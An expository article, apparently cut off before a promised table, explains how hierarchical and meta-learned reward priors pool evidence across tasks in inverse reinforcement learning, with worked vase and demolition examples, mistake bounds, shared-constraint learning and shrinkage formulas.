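# Hierarchical and meta-learned reward priors shared across many tasks

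## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why one task is not enough

A reward prior is a probability distribution over reward functions that a system holds before it sees any evidence from the current task. A designer usually picks it, but hierarchical and meta-learned reward priors are learned from other tasks. The system infers what people wanted in several related problems, finds what those wants have in common, and uses that to form its prior for the next problem. This is part of reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, write or choose. It also borrows heavily from statistics, where pooling evidence across similar problems is an old technique.

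Behaviour in one task is almost always compatible with many different rewards, and some of those rewards would lead to very different behaviour in other tasks. Reward priors shared across tasks address this ambiguity.

### Decision processes, policies and demonstrations

A Markov decision process is the standard model of someone making a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The total reward along a sequence of states and actions is its return, and a discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the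 highest expected return.

Take a household robot that has to cross a room. Its states are its position and the condition of any vase in the way; its actions are moves. Suppose people care about two features of a trip: whether the robot reaches the goal ($g$, either 0 or 1) and how many vases it breaks ($v$). The return of a trip is then a weighted sum,

$$w_g\,g + w_v\,v,$$

and the two weights are the whole reward function. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list weighted sums of features among the common forms for an unknown reward. A task is one problem with its own reward function. Depending on the study, different tasks may be different goals, different people giving demonstrations, or different users of a product.

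Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by someone pursuing the task's reward, and looks for the reward that best explains them. Learning the reward has an advantage over copying the behaviour, because the reward still applies when the environment changes. If the furniture in a room is moved, for example, the copied actions no longer work, but the reward is the same. Arora and Doshi describe this as a main advantage of IRL.

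### From reward to behaviour

To treat behaviour as evidence one needs a model of how a reward produces behaviour, including imperfect behaviour. The usual model makes good choices exponentially more likely than bad ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to whole trajectories:

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w\cdot\phi(\xi)\big)}{Z(w)}$$

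Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its feature totals, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every trajectory open to the demonstrator. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. (The formula is exact when actions have certain outcomes. With chance involved, it needs the transition probabilities as well.)

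A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had applied the exponential to single actions, making the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the best expected return still available after taking $a$. The number $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At zero the demonstrator acts at random, and at large values nearly optimally. The two versions can disagree. In Ziebart and colleagues' example of three equally good routes, the trajectory version gives each route a probability of one third, while the action version gives one route a half and the other two a quarter each, because those two share an early move and split its probability. The argument here works with either version.

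The denominator matters more. The likelihood compares what the demonstrator did with what they could have done in that environment. If a feature takes the same value in every available trajectory, it cancels out of the fraction, and its weight does not affect the probability of any trajectory.

### Many rewards, one demonstration

Put a vase in the room. The demonstrator has three options: walk round the vase to the goal (return $w_g$), walk through it to the goal ($w_g + w_v$), or stay put (0). Someone walks round. The probability of that choice is

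$$P(\text{walk round}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{w_v} + e^{-w_g}}.$$

Suppose one person cares a great deal about arriving and a little about the vase, with weights $(10, -1)$, and another has weights $(1, -10)$. The formula gives both the same probability of walking round, about 0.73, so we cannot tell them apart from a record of careful walks, however long. But if the vase blocks the corridor entirely, going through is worth $+9$ to the first person and $-9$ to the second.

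We could tell the two people apart by their mistakes. The first should break the vase on about 27% of trips, and the second should fail to set out about 27% of the time. But a skilled demonstrator makes few mistakes, and if we assume perfectly optimal behaviour there are none to learn from, because walking round is the best choice for any positive $w_g$ and negative $w_v$.

If we remove the vase from the room, only two options remain, and the probability of reaching the goal becomes $1/(1+e^{-w_g})$, which does not depend on the vase weight $w_v$. The likelihood is the same whether breaking a vase is bad, neutral or good, so a thousand demonstrations in this room would give a close estimate of $w_g$ but no information about $w_v$.

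Ng and Russell described the general problem, which they called degeneracy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, including the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate differences in how a reward is represented from differences that a better experiment could reveal. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to every state, changes only the representation and doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. Their example of the second kind is a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a second square $y$ is too, and the agent passes through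 it whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows. The observed policy fits both explanations, and distinguishing them requires observing the agent in a grid with different walls.

Amin and Singh also measured how much a single environment leaves open. They simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and let the learner see the agent's complete policy. Across 100 random mazes, each with a range of settings for the algorithm, the best result from a single maze still had an error above 5 on its worst square. These are small simulated worlds with a perfectly rational agent, so the number itself does not carry over to people. The conditions favoured the learner, though, and one environment was still not enough. (Behaviour from further environments narrows the set of candidates.)

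Whether leftover ambiguity matters depends on what one means to do with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a precise condition. Let $f(R)$ be the data that reward $R$ would generate in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be the thing one wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy for the place where the robot will work. The data suffice if

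$$f(R_1)=f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. Demonstrations from an empty room pass this test when the robot will work in other empty rooms. They fail it when the robot will work in a furnished flat. Since the condition already assumes infinite data, collecting more demonstrations of the same kind cannot repair a failure.

### What the prior settles

Bayesian IRL accepts that the data will not single out one reward and computes a probability for each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir wrote it as Bayes' rule with the exponential-choice likelihood inside:

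$$P(w \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid w)\,P(w).$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $P(w)$ is the prior, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over rewards given $D$.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual case for a prior, which is that it softens the effect of a small dataset. The prior should then matter less as data accumulate. This holds for $w_g$ in the empty room but not for $w_v$, because the likelihood there does not contain $w_v$. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, the posterior for $w_v$ after a thousand demonstrations is exactly the prior. If the prior links them, say because people in a hurry tend to care less about ornaments, evidence about $w_g$ does shift the posterior for $w_v$, but the link itself came from the prior.

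This directly affects how the robot acts. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the reward is uncertain, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. A robot that follows this rule and has only seen empty rooms will therefore act on the prior mean of $w_v$. If that mean is $-5$, the robot will take a somewhat longer route to spare a vase, but if it is zero, the robot will go straight through the vase whenever that shortens the trip.

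Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ for someone with no opinion, and bell-shaped or sharply peaked priors centred on zero when most states probably do not matter. These apparently neutral priors also average zero, so they all amount to indifference about vases.

An algorithm that returns a single reward without an explicit prior still needs a rule for choosing among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, and that rule works as a prior. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that made the observed policy outperform its alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a sharply peaked (Laplace) prior. Choi and Kim (2011) then showed that most earlier IRL algorithms also search for the most probable reward under some prior.

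Ramachandran and Amir tested a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards, using simulated adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. With this prior, they recovered the true rewards significantly better than with uniform or Gaussian priors. But they wrote it by hand, from their own knowledge of how such games work, and listed how to construct more informative priors among their open questions. One way is to learn the prior from other tasks.

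### A written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward function can also be treated as evidence about what a person wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed interpreting it in the context of the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that the probability of a designer writing a given reward rises exponentially with the true reward earned by the behaviour it produces in those environments. In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave under the designed reward in the original environment, treats that behaviour as the designer's demonstration, and runs ordinary IRL on it. A designer who pictured only empty rooms may have left vases out of the reward, and the omission is then no evidence that vases are worthless. In their experiment, the designer writes a reward for a map of dirt, grass and targets, and the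 robot later meets a map that is 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally ran into lava more often than one that inferred a distribution over true rewards and planned for the worst case in a sample from it. This caution is indiscriminate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Evidence from other tasks about how people value lava and gold could allow the robot to distinguish between them.

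### Three things to do with many tasks

Suppose a system has demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_n$ from $n$ households whose reward weights are $w_1,\dots,w_n$. It might try to do three things with these demonstrations.

The simplest approach is to assume that all the weights are equal and fit one reward to everything. Ziebart and colleagues did this with 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They recorded over 100,000 miles of driving, cut it into about 13,000 trips, and assumed that one set of weights for road types, speeds, lanes and turns applied to every trip, with only the destination changing. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their model shared 79% of its distance with the driver's real route, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. So one reward for everybody can be a useful approximation. Because the study fitted all the drivers together, we can't tell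 how much of the remaining mismatch came from drivers who wanted different things. In the vase example, the assumption fails if one household owns porcelain and another owns plastic, because the fitted weight would be a compromise that suits neither.

Multi-task learning keeps a separate reward for each household but estimates them jointly, so data from one household can improve the estimate for another. If a household's demonstrations happen to come from an empty room, the estimate of its vase weight comes largely from the other households' data. The system is evaluated on the $n$ households it has already seen.

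In meta-learning, a system is trained on data from the first $n$ households and tested on how well it does in household $n+1$ after very little data from that home. A hierarchical model, in which each task's reward is drawn from a shared, unknown prior, can provide both reward estimates for the old tasks and a prior for the next one.

In both cases, the likelihood is flat in the empty room, because the demonstrations there are equally probable whether or not vases matter. That is why a shared prior is useful, and also why a bad one is hard to correct. If all the earlier households owned plastic vases, the robot would arrive in the next home confident that vases do not matter, and no number of demonstrations in an empty hallway would change that.

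Much therefore depends on what the tasks have in common. They may share a component of the reward, as when every household wants its vases intact but each also has its own errand. They may share only a distribution, so that the weight the reward places on intact vases differs from home to home but clusters around a typical value with a typical spread. The tasks may fall into groups, with one reward for each group. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides observations in this way, so that several simple rewards can replace a single complicated one. The tasks may share a basis, which is a small set of reward functions whose weighted sums give the reward of every task. Finally, they may share a starting point, a set of parameters for a reward network that a few steps of training on a new task's data turn into a good reward for that task. This last approach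 doesn't require anyone to write down a distribution over rewards.

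## A reward component common to every task

A person who fetches coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues has a different goal each time. Throughout the day, though, the same person wants to stay healthy, keep their money and stay within the law. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as a sum:

$$Y_t=\theta_\star+R_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the reward the person pursues in task $t$. The learner knows $R_t$, the part specific to that task, but not $\theta_\star$, the part common to every task. Giving every task the same $\theta_\star$ is a very strong assumption. It sets the between-task variance of the unknown part to zero, so whatever the learner finds out about $\theta_\star$ in one task applies fully to all the others.

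The main example is a self-driving car. $R_t$ might reward the car for completing a parallel park, which is easy to specify. $\theta_\star$ covers what makes someone a good driver on any trip, such as courtesy to pedestrians and other cars, and is hard to write down. A car that maximises $R_t$ alone may park correctly but block in the cars next to it.

### What the learner can hope to identify

In each task the learner sees the environment and $R_t$ and proposes a policy. If the person finds that this policy falls short of the best policy under $Y_t$ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, that counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy. The learner starts with a range of possible values for each state's entry in $\theta_\star$, from $-1$ to $1$, rather than a probability distribution.

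A demonstration shows the policy's state occupancy $\eta$, the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state. These shares sum to one, and the policy's value is the dot product $Y_t\cdot\eta$.

Amin and colleagues call two candidates $\theta$ and $\theta'$ behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task, and they prove that this happens only when the two differ by the same constant in every state. Adding a constant $c$ to every state raises the value of every policy by exactly $c$, so the optimal policies stay the same. For the other direction, suppose the difference is not constant, and let the task reward be $R=-\theta'$. A person with $\theta'$ then has a total reward of zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. A person with $\theta$ still prefers some state $j$ to some state $i$. In a world where a person at $i$ can either stay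 or move to $j$ for good, staying is therefore optimal under $\theta'$ but not under $\theta$.

Rescaling $\theta_\star$ alone changes behaviour, because the known $R_t$ fixes the unit of reward. If $R_t$ gives a reward of 3 for a shortcut that breaks a vase, a person who values the vase at 2 takes the shortcut, but a person who values it at 4 doesn't.

### Binary search over tasks

If the learner may choose the tasks, it can find $\theta_\star$ quickly. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at zero, which removes the arbitrary constant. In every other state, the person can either stay for good or move to the reference state for good. The person stays if $\theta_\star(s)+R_t(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. The learner adjusts $R_t(s)$, in effect a reward for staying, until the person is nearly indifferent.

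Take one state, a room with a broken vase on the floor, and suppose its true value is $-0.6$.

| Demonstration | Payment $R_t(s)$ | Total reward | The person | Range left for $\theta_\star(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |

The midpoint of the last range, $-0.625$, can be wrong by at most 0.125. Each further demonstration halves the largest possible error, so the learner needs $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations for accuracy $\epsilon$, and seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration gives an answer for every state at once. But with a thousand states, the person must make a thousand decisions in each demonstration. The learner must also be able to assign any reward or penalty to any state, which nobody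 can do outside a simulation.

### When the learner cannot choose the tasks

A household robot has to do tasks in whatever order they arrive. Amin and colleagues cover every possible order by letting an adversary pick the tasks, and they require only that the learner make a limited number of mistakes.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every value of $\theta_\star$ still in play. In each task the learner acts as if the centre $c_t$ were the truth. Suppose it makes a mistake, and let $\Delta$ be the demonstrated occupancy minus the occupancy of its own policy. Two inequalities follow:

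$$(\theta_\star+R_t)\cdot\Delta>\epsilon,\qquad (c_t+R_t)\cdot\Delta\le 0.$$

The first holds because the person's policy was better by more than $\epsilon$, and the second because the learner's policy was the best one for its own guess. Subtracting gives

$$(\theta_\star-c_t)\cdot\Delta>\epsilon.$$

The task reward has dropped out, and what remains places $\theta_\star$ on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. In $d$ dimensions this multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The cuts never remove candidates within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth, so the volume cannot shrink forever, and the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

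$$M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}=O\!\left(d^2\log\frac d\epsilon\right).$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is the number of features, regardless of the number of states. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst-case bound is 48 mistakes for two features and about 1,065 for ten. Any algorithm must make at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case, because an adversary can ask about one component at a time and choose $R_t$ so that the possible answers are equally likely given what the learner has observed.

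Later work has tightened bounds for a closely related problem, in which a system recommends an action and then sees the one the user prefers. Oki and Sakaue (2026) show in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that, for a broad class of action sets, the total shortfall stays of order $d\log d$ however long the sequence runs.

None of this guarantees that the learner identifies $\theta_\star$. If the adversary sends the same empty room every day, the learner copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes, but it learns nothing about vases. The first furnished room may come after ten thousand days. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could produce another mistake, the centre is within $\epsilon$ of $\theta_\star$, but the learner cannot bring this about. The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur,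 so a long run without errors may only mean that the tasks were similar.

Choosing $R_t$ in a fixed environment helps the learner only if the available policies differ in every direction that matters, and in the empty room they do not.

Real people also demonstrate single trips rather than complete policies, so Amin and colleagues have the person take over from the state where the agent went wrong, since a new trip from the start might never reach it. The learner averages a batch of these corrections before each cut, which raises the bound to roughly $d^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

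### Common-sense rewards for a robot arm

These theorems assume small worlds in which the learner can compute optimal policies exactly. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tried the same split with neural networks in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, and they call the shared part the common-sense reward. For a household robot whose task is to take out the rubbish, for example, the common-sense reward would cover handling delicate things with care and closing cupboard doors.

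They used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Meta-World supplies only task rewards, so they wrote two common-sense rewards. One is highest when the tip of the arm moves at a target speed of 0.8, and the other when the absolute values of the motor commands add up to 3. Neither depends on the task, which should make them easy to transfer.

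The learning method is adversarial. A policy tries to act like the expert, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell their steps apart. For task $t$, with known reward $\bar r_t$ and policy $\pi_t$, the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

$$D_t=\frac{\exp(f+\bar r_t)}{\exp(f+\bar r_t)+\pi_t}.$$

Each task has its own policy, but all tasks share the network $f$, so $f$ has to account for whatever the task rewards leave out.

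When trained on 60,000 expert trajectories from one task, the policy picked up the right speed while $f$ was still learning. But when $f$ was frozen and used to train a new agent from scratch on the same task with the same target, the new agent did not learn the behaviour. The correlation between the learned and the true common-sense reward was 0.18. The policy and the reward had trained in alternation, which does not guarantee that the final reward can teach an agent from scratch. A well-behaved agent is therefore poor evidence that the reward is good, and a prior for other tasks needs a good reward.

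Glazer and colleagues then changed the training data to five targets within one task, such as five drawer positions. New agents trained with the resulting rewards reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on new targets in that task, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. In the next experiment, an agent trained without a common-sense reward reached about 40%, so rewards learned from a single task seem to have given almost no benefit on other tasks.

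Finally they trained on six tasks with five targets each and tested on a task outside that set.

| Agent on the unseen task | Average speed (target 0.8) | Average command size (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with the true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Task reward plus learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |

Agents with the learned reward still completed the task about 99% of the time or more. The correlation with the true reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. A comparison method that learned each task's reward without splitting it succeeded on only 64% to 68% of attempts, even though it also received demonstrations of the test task.

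Variety probably helps because a network trained only on drawers can fit the expert's steps using features of drawers, and that fit fails once the training tasks also include buttons. Six tasks were enough to learn a reward with one number in it. But a reward for taking care with delicate objects would depend on what the objects are, and the experiment doesn't show how many tasks are needed to learn that.

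### Constraints shared across tasks

Some of what people want in every task looks more like a rule than a preference. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer such rules from the routes a demonstrator didn't take. If the objective is known and the demonstrator is competent, a route that scores better on that objective than the one they chose was probably forbidden.

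*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a game that works with neural networks. One player trains a policy for each task, using that task's known reward. The other picks a constraint that penalises those policies as heavily as possible compared with the experts. With only one task, the constraint tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. For example, a kitchen robot that has only watched someone make toast may learn a constraint against opening the fridge.

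Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The constraint learned from a single task included nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work either. Only a constraint trained on all ten tasks together came close to the real maze. According to their theory, identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be giving up some reward because of the constraint. They think this requirement is too demanding, so they prove instead that, with enough tasks from one distribution, the learned constraint keeps the agent nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks from that distribution.

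It may seem that a constraint is just a large negative entry in $\theta_\star$. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that this can fail even when every task reward is known. Suppose a household allows its robot to cross the lawn on at most half of its trips. Crossing is worth 1 in the first task and 10 in the second, and in both the best permitted policy crosses exactly half the time. A robot that faces a penalty instead of a limit will mix the two routes only if the penalty exactly cancels the gain. That requires a penalty of 1 in the first task and 10 in the second, so no single $\theta_\star$ fits both. (Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling their constraint for each task.)

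The problem also appeared in a driving simulator. Lindner and colleagues learned penalties from cars turning left and right, then rewarded the car for going straight. The car usually avoided crashes, for which it also lost reward, but it broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles. Violations became much more frequent, probably because the penalty was the wrong size for the new reward. The researchers' own method permits only mixtures of behaviour that demonstrators have shown to be safe. With this method the car stayed safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the method found no permitted policy, the car stood still before the junction.

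A learned constraint can also depend on how the demonstrator is able to move. A lorry driver brakes long before a wall, so the demonstrations never show the lorry close to the wall at speed. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint learning recovers all the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure, not just the failures themselves. They confirmed this with two simulated cars and about 200 tasks, where the less agile car produced a larger forbidden region. A bicycle that inherited the lorry's constraint would therefore be far too cautious, and learning from more tasks with the same lorry would not help. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles that handle differently and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. *Towards the Transferability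 of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly shows that two experts are enough for a reward to transfer if their environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways.

### Unknown task rewards and imperfect people

The case for assuming a known $R_t$ is that goals are easier to specify than how a person prefers to pursue them. But an error in $R_t$ also causes an error in the estimate of $\theta_\star$. If the parking reward leaves out that the driver is in a hurry, the learner fits $\theta_\star$ to the resulting fast, rough manoeuvre, as though this person always drove that way.

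Without any knowledge of $R_t$, the split is not unique, because adding any vector $v$ to $\theta_\star$ and subtracting it from every task reward leaves each sum unchanged. Choosing one split requires a further assumption. *Transferable Constraint Learning*, a method by Jang and colleagues described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attributes as much of the reward as possible to the task and treats the remainder as shared.

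Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that the shared part is a set of forbidden places and that the demonstrators fall into a few types. Their algorithm repeatedly sorts unlabelled trajectories into types, fits reward weights to each type, and adds forbidden places that make all the data more likely. They tested it on a six-by-six grid with ten trajectories from a walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither walker had reason to visit, because the trajectories varied too little for it to distinguish unattractive places from forbidden ones.

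The assumption that the person acts optimally is just as fragile. If the person in the earlier binary search stays in the room by accident in the first demonstration, the learner concludes that $\theta_\star(s)$ lies between 0 and 1. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate settles at 0, when the true value is $-0.6$. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out the same weakness in ellipsoid cuts, where a suboptimal choice can exclude the true vector from the half that remains.

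The learner can remedy random slips by asking again, but repetition does not help against an error that every demonstrator shares. Oki and Sakaue's method detects inconsistent feedback as it runs, and its bound grows in proportion to the amount of corruption. Kim and colleagues' method only needs experts to be safe, not optimal. When they added noise to the experts' actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the agents earned more reward than the experts and were just as safe.

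### A demolition job

The assumption that $\theta_\star$ never changes is hardest to defend when a task reverses an ordinary rule. For example, a robot might learn from household chores that each broken object reduces the reward by 5, and then be asked by its owner to knock down a wall.

If $R_t$ gives a reward of 20 for removing that wall, the robot's net reward for removing it is 15. The robot still spares the piano, because $R_t$ gives no reward for breaking it. The sum $\theta_\star+R_t$ therefore works for a demolition job if $R_t$ specifies exactly what should be removed. If $R_t$ instead gives 8 for every object cleared from the room, the robot gets a net reward of 3 for removing the wall and another 3 for smashing the piano. The owner doesn't mind losing the wall but minds very much about the piano, and a single weight on breakage cannot represent both preferences.

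Learning makes things worse. Let the owner's weight on breakage be $-5$ at home and 0 on the building site, and let the learner believe it is one number between $-10$ and 0. On the site $R_t$ pays 3 for the finished job. At home the alternative to breaking a vase is a detour that costs 4. Apply the ellipsoid method, which in one dimension just halves an interval:

1. The learner's guess is $-5$, so it refuses the demolition job. The owner corrects it, and the range becomes $-5$ to 0.
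2. The guess is now $-2.5$, so at home the robot breaks a vase to avoid the detour. The correction leaves $-5$ to $-2.5$.
3. With a guess of $-3.75$ it breaks another vase, and the range becomes $-5$ to $-3.75$.
4. The guess of $-4.375$ protects vases, but the robot refuses the next demolition job, and the range becomes $-4.375$ to $-3.75$.

The job is worth doing only if the weight is above $-3$, and the last range contains no such value, so the robot will refuse every demolition job from now on. The corrections on the site also keep pushing its guess up towards $-3.75$, where it starts breaking vases at home again. The mistake bound no longer applies, because no constant $\theta_\star$ fits what the owner does.

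Hard constraints fail differently. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that other rewards can outweigh a learned punishment in a new environment, while a learned constraint still prevents the behaviour. A robot with the constraint "break nothing" would therefore refuse a demolition job, however large the reward. Adding demolition work to the training tasks doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues consider only constraints that every expert satisfies, so a single demolition expert would rule out "break nothing" for kitchen tasks too.

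One fix is to choose a better feature. If $\theta_\star$ penalises breaking things that the owner wants to keep, the same weight works at home and on the site. But the robot then has to know which things the owner wants to keep, which is a large part of what it was trying to learn. The other fix is to let the weight on breakage vary between tasks. This removes the contradiction, but years of careful behaviour at home then provide only probabilistic evidence of what the owner wants on the site.

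## Rewards drawn from a common distribution

A hierarchical model treats each task's reward as a draw from one shared prior, which lets the weight on breakage differ between a home and a building site. The prior is initially unknown, so the system estimates it together with the rewards.

### The levels of the model

Take the weight that different households put on a broken vase. The model has five levels:

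1. The hyperprior $\eta$ is a probability distribution over possible shared priors. A person chooses it. It might allow the typical weight $\mu$ to be anything between $-20$ and 0 and favour small values of the between-task variance $\tau^2$.
2. The shared prior is one of those distributions, such as a normal distribution with mean $-5$ and variance 1. It is the same for every household.
3. The task reward $w_i$ is household $i$'s own weight, a draw from the shared prior.
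4. The policy $\pi_i$ is how the household behaves given that weight, for example under the exponential choice rule with some level of skill.
5. The demonstration $D_i$ is a record of that policy in action.

The system knows only the top and bottom levels, and it infers everything in between with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n,\mu,\tau^2\mid D_1,\dots,D_n)\;\propto\;\eta(\mu,\tau^2)\prod_{i=1}^n P(D_i\mid w_i)\,N(w_i;\mu,\tau^2).$$

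For fixed $\mu$ and $\tau^2$, the right-hand side is a product with one factor per household, so one household's demonstrations would not affect the estimate of another's weight. They affect it only because $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ are unknown. For example, careful behaviour in the first household lowers the estimate of $w_1$, which lowers the estimate of $\mu$, which lowers the estimate of $w_2$.

This structure comes from statistics. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (2021) applies it to systems that repeatedly choose among actions with unknown payoffs, and cites Lindley and Smith (1972) for the general model.

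### Exchangeable tasks

The model gives every household the same prior, which makes sense only if nothing known in advance sets one household apart. Formally, the households' parameters must be exchangeable. The course notes *shrinkage and hierarchical models* define parameters as exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on their labels, so swapping households 3 and 7 does not change it. Independent draws from a known distribution are a special case, but exchangeable weights can also be dependent. For example, when $\mu$ is unknown, nine households with weights near $-5$ make it more likely that a tenth household's weight is also near $-5$.

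The notes illustrate this with Efron and Morris's data on 18 baseball players, which were used to predict each player's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 at-bats. Someone who has only those records has no reason to treat any player differently, but would have one after learning that a player had just injured his wrist.

Exchangeability therefore describes what the modeller knows, so exchangeable tasks may still differ a great deal. A robot that knows task 10 is a demolition job should not treat it as exchangeable with household chores. The usual remedy is to include the known difference in the mean, for instance $\mu_i=a+b\,x_i$, where $x_i$ is 1 for demolition jobs and 0 otherwise. The tasks are then exchangeable within each kind. But if the robot has seen only one demolition job, it has little evidence about $b$, so its estimate will depend heavily on the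 hyperprior.

### Partial pooling

The effect of a shared prior is easiest to see with normal distributions. Suppose that household $i$'s demonstrations, taken alone, give a reading $y$ of its vase weight $w$, with an error of variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose for now that $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ are known. Then

$$y\mid w\sim N(w,\sigma^2),\qquad w\sim N(\mu,\tau^2).$$

The posterior for $w$ is proportional to the product of the two densities. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

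$$-\frac{(y-w)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also normal, and setting the derivative to zero gives its mean:

$$\hat w=\frac{y/\sigma^2+\mu/\tau^2}{1/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2}=(1-B)\,y+B\,\mu,\qquad B=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

The posterior variance is $1/(1/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2)$, which equals $(1-B)\sigma^2$, where the shrinkage weight $B$ is the fraction of the estimate that comes from the shared prior. $B$ is large when the household's own data are noisy or when households differ little.

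Suppose vase weights average $-5$ across households, with variance 1, and a new household's few demonstrations give a reading of $-1$ with error variance 4. Then $B=4/(4+1)=0.8$, and the estimate is

$$0.2\times(-1)+0.8\times(-5)=-4.2.$$

Pooling reduces the variance of the estimate from 4 to 0.8. A robot that relied on the reading alone would break a vase to avoid a detour with a penalty of 3, whereas a robot that used the pooled estimate would take the detour.

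With four times as many demonstrations and the same reading, $\sigma^2$ would fall to 1, $B$ would fall to 0.5, and the estimate would move to $-3$. The University of Toronto course notes *hierarchical models* make the same point about counties. If a county has 30 measurements, its own data should dominate the estimate; if it has two, the overall mean should get most of the weight; and if it has none, the estimate is the overall mean. An empty room provides no measurements of the vase weight, so $\sigma^2$ is infinite, $B=1$, and the estimate is $\mu$.

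Partial pooling lies between two simpler methods, complete pooling and no pooling. *Chapter 16 (Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors* of the statistics textbook *Bayes Rules!* explains them using the popularity of songs by different artists. Complete pooling combines all the songs and ignores who recorded them. No pooling analyses each artist separately, even those with only three or four songs. In the formula, complete pooling corresponds to $\tau^2=0$ and no pooling to an infinite $\tau^2$.

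The table compares the methods for a reading with error variance 4. The last three columns give each method's average squared error over all households.

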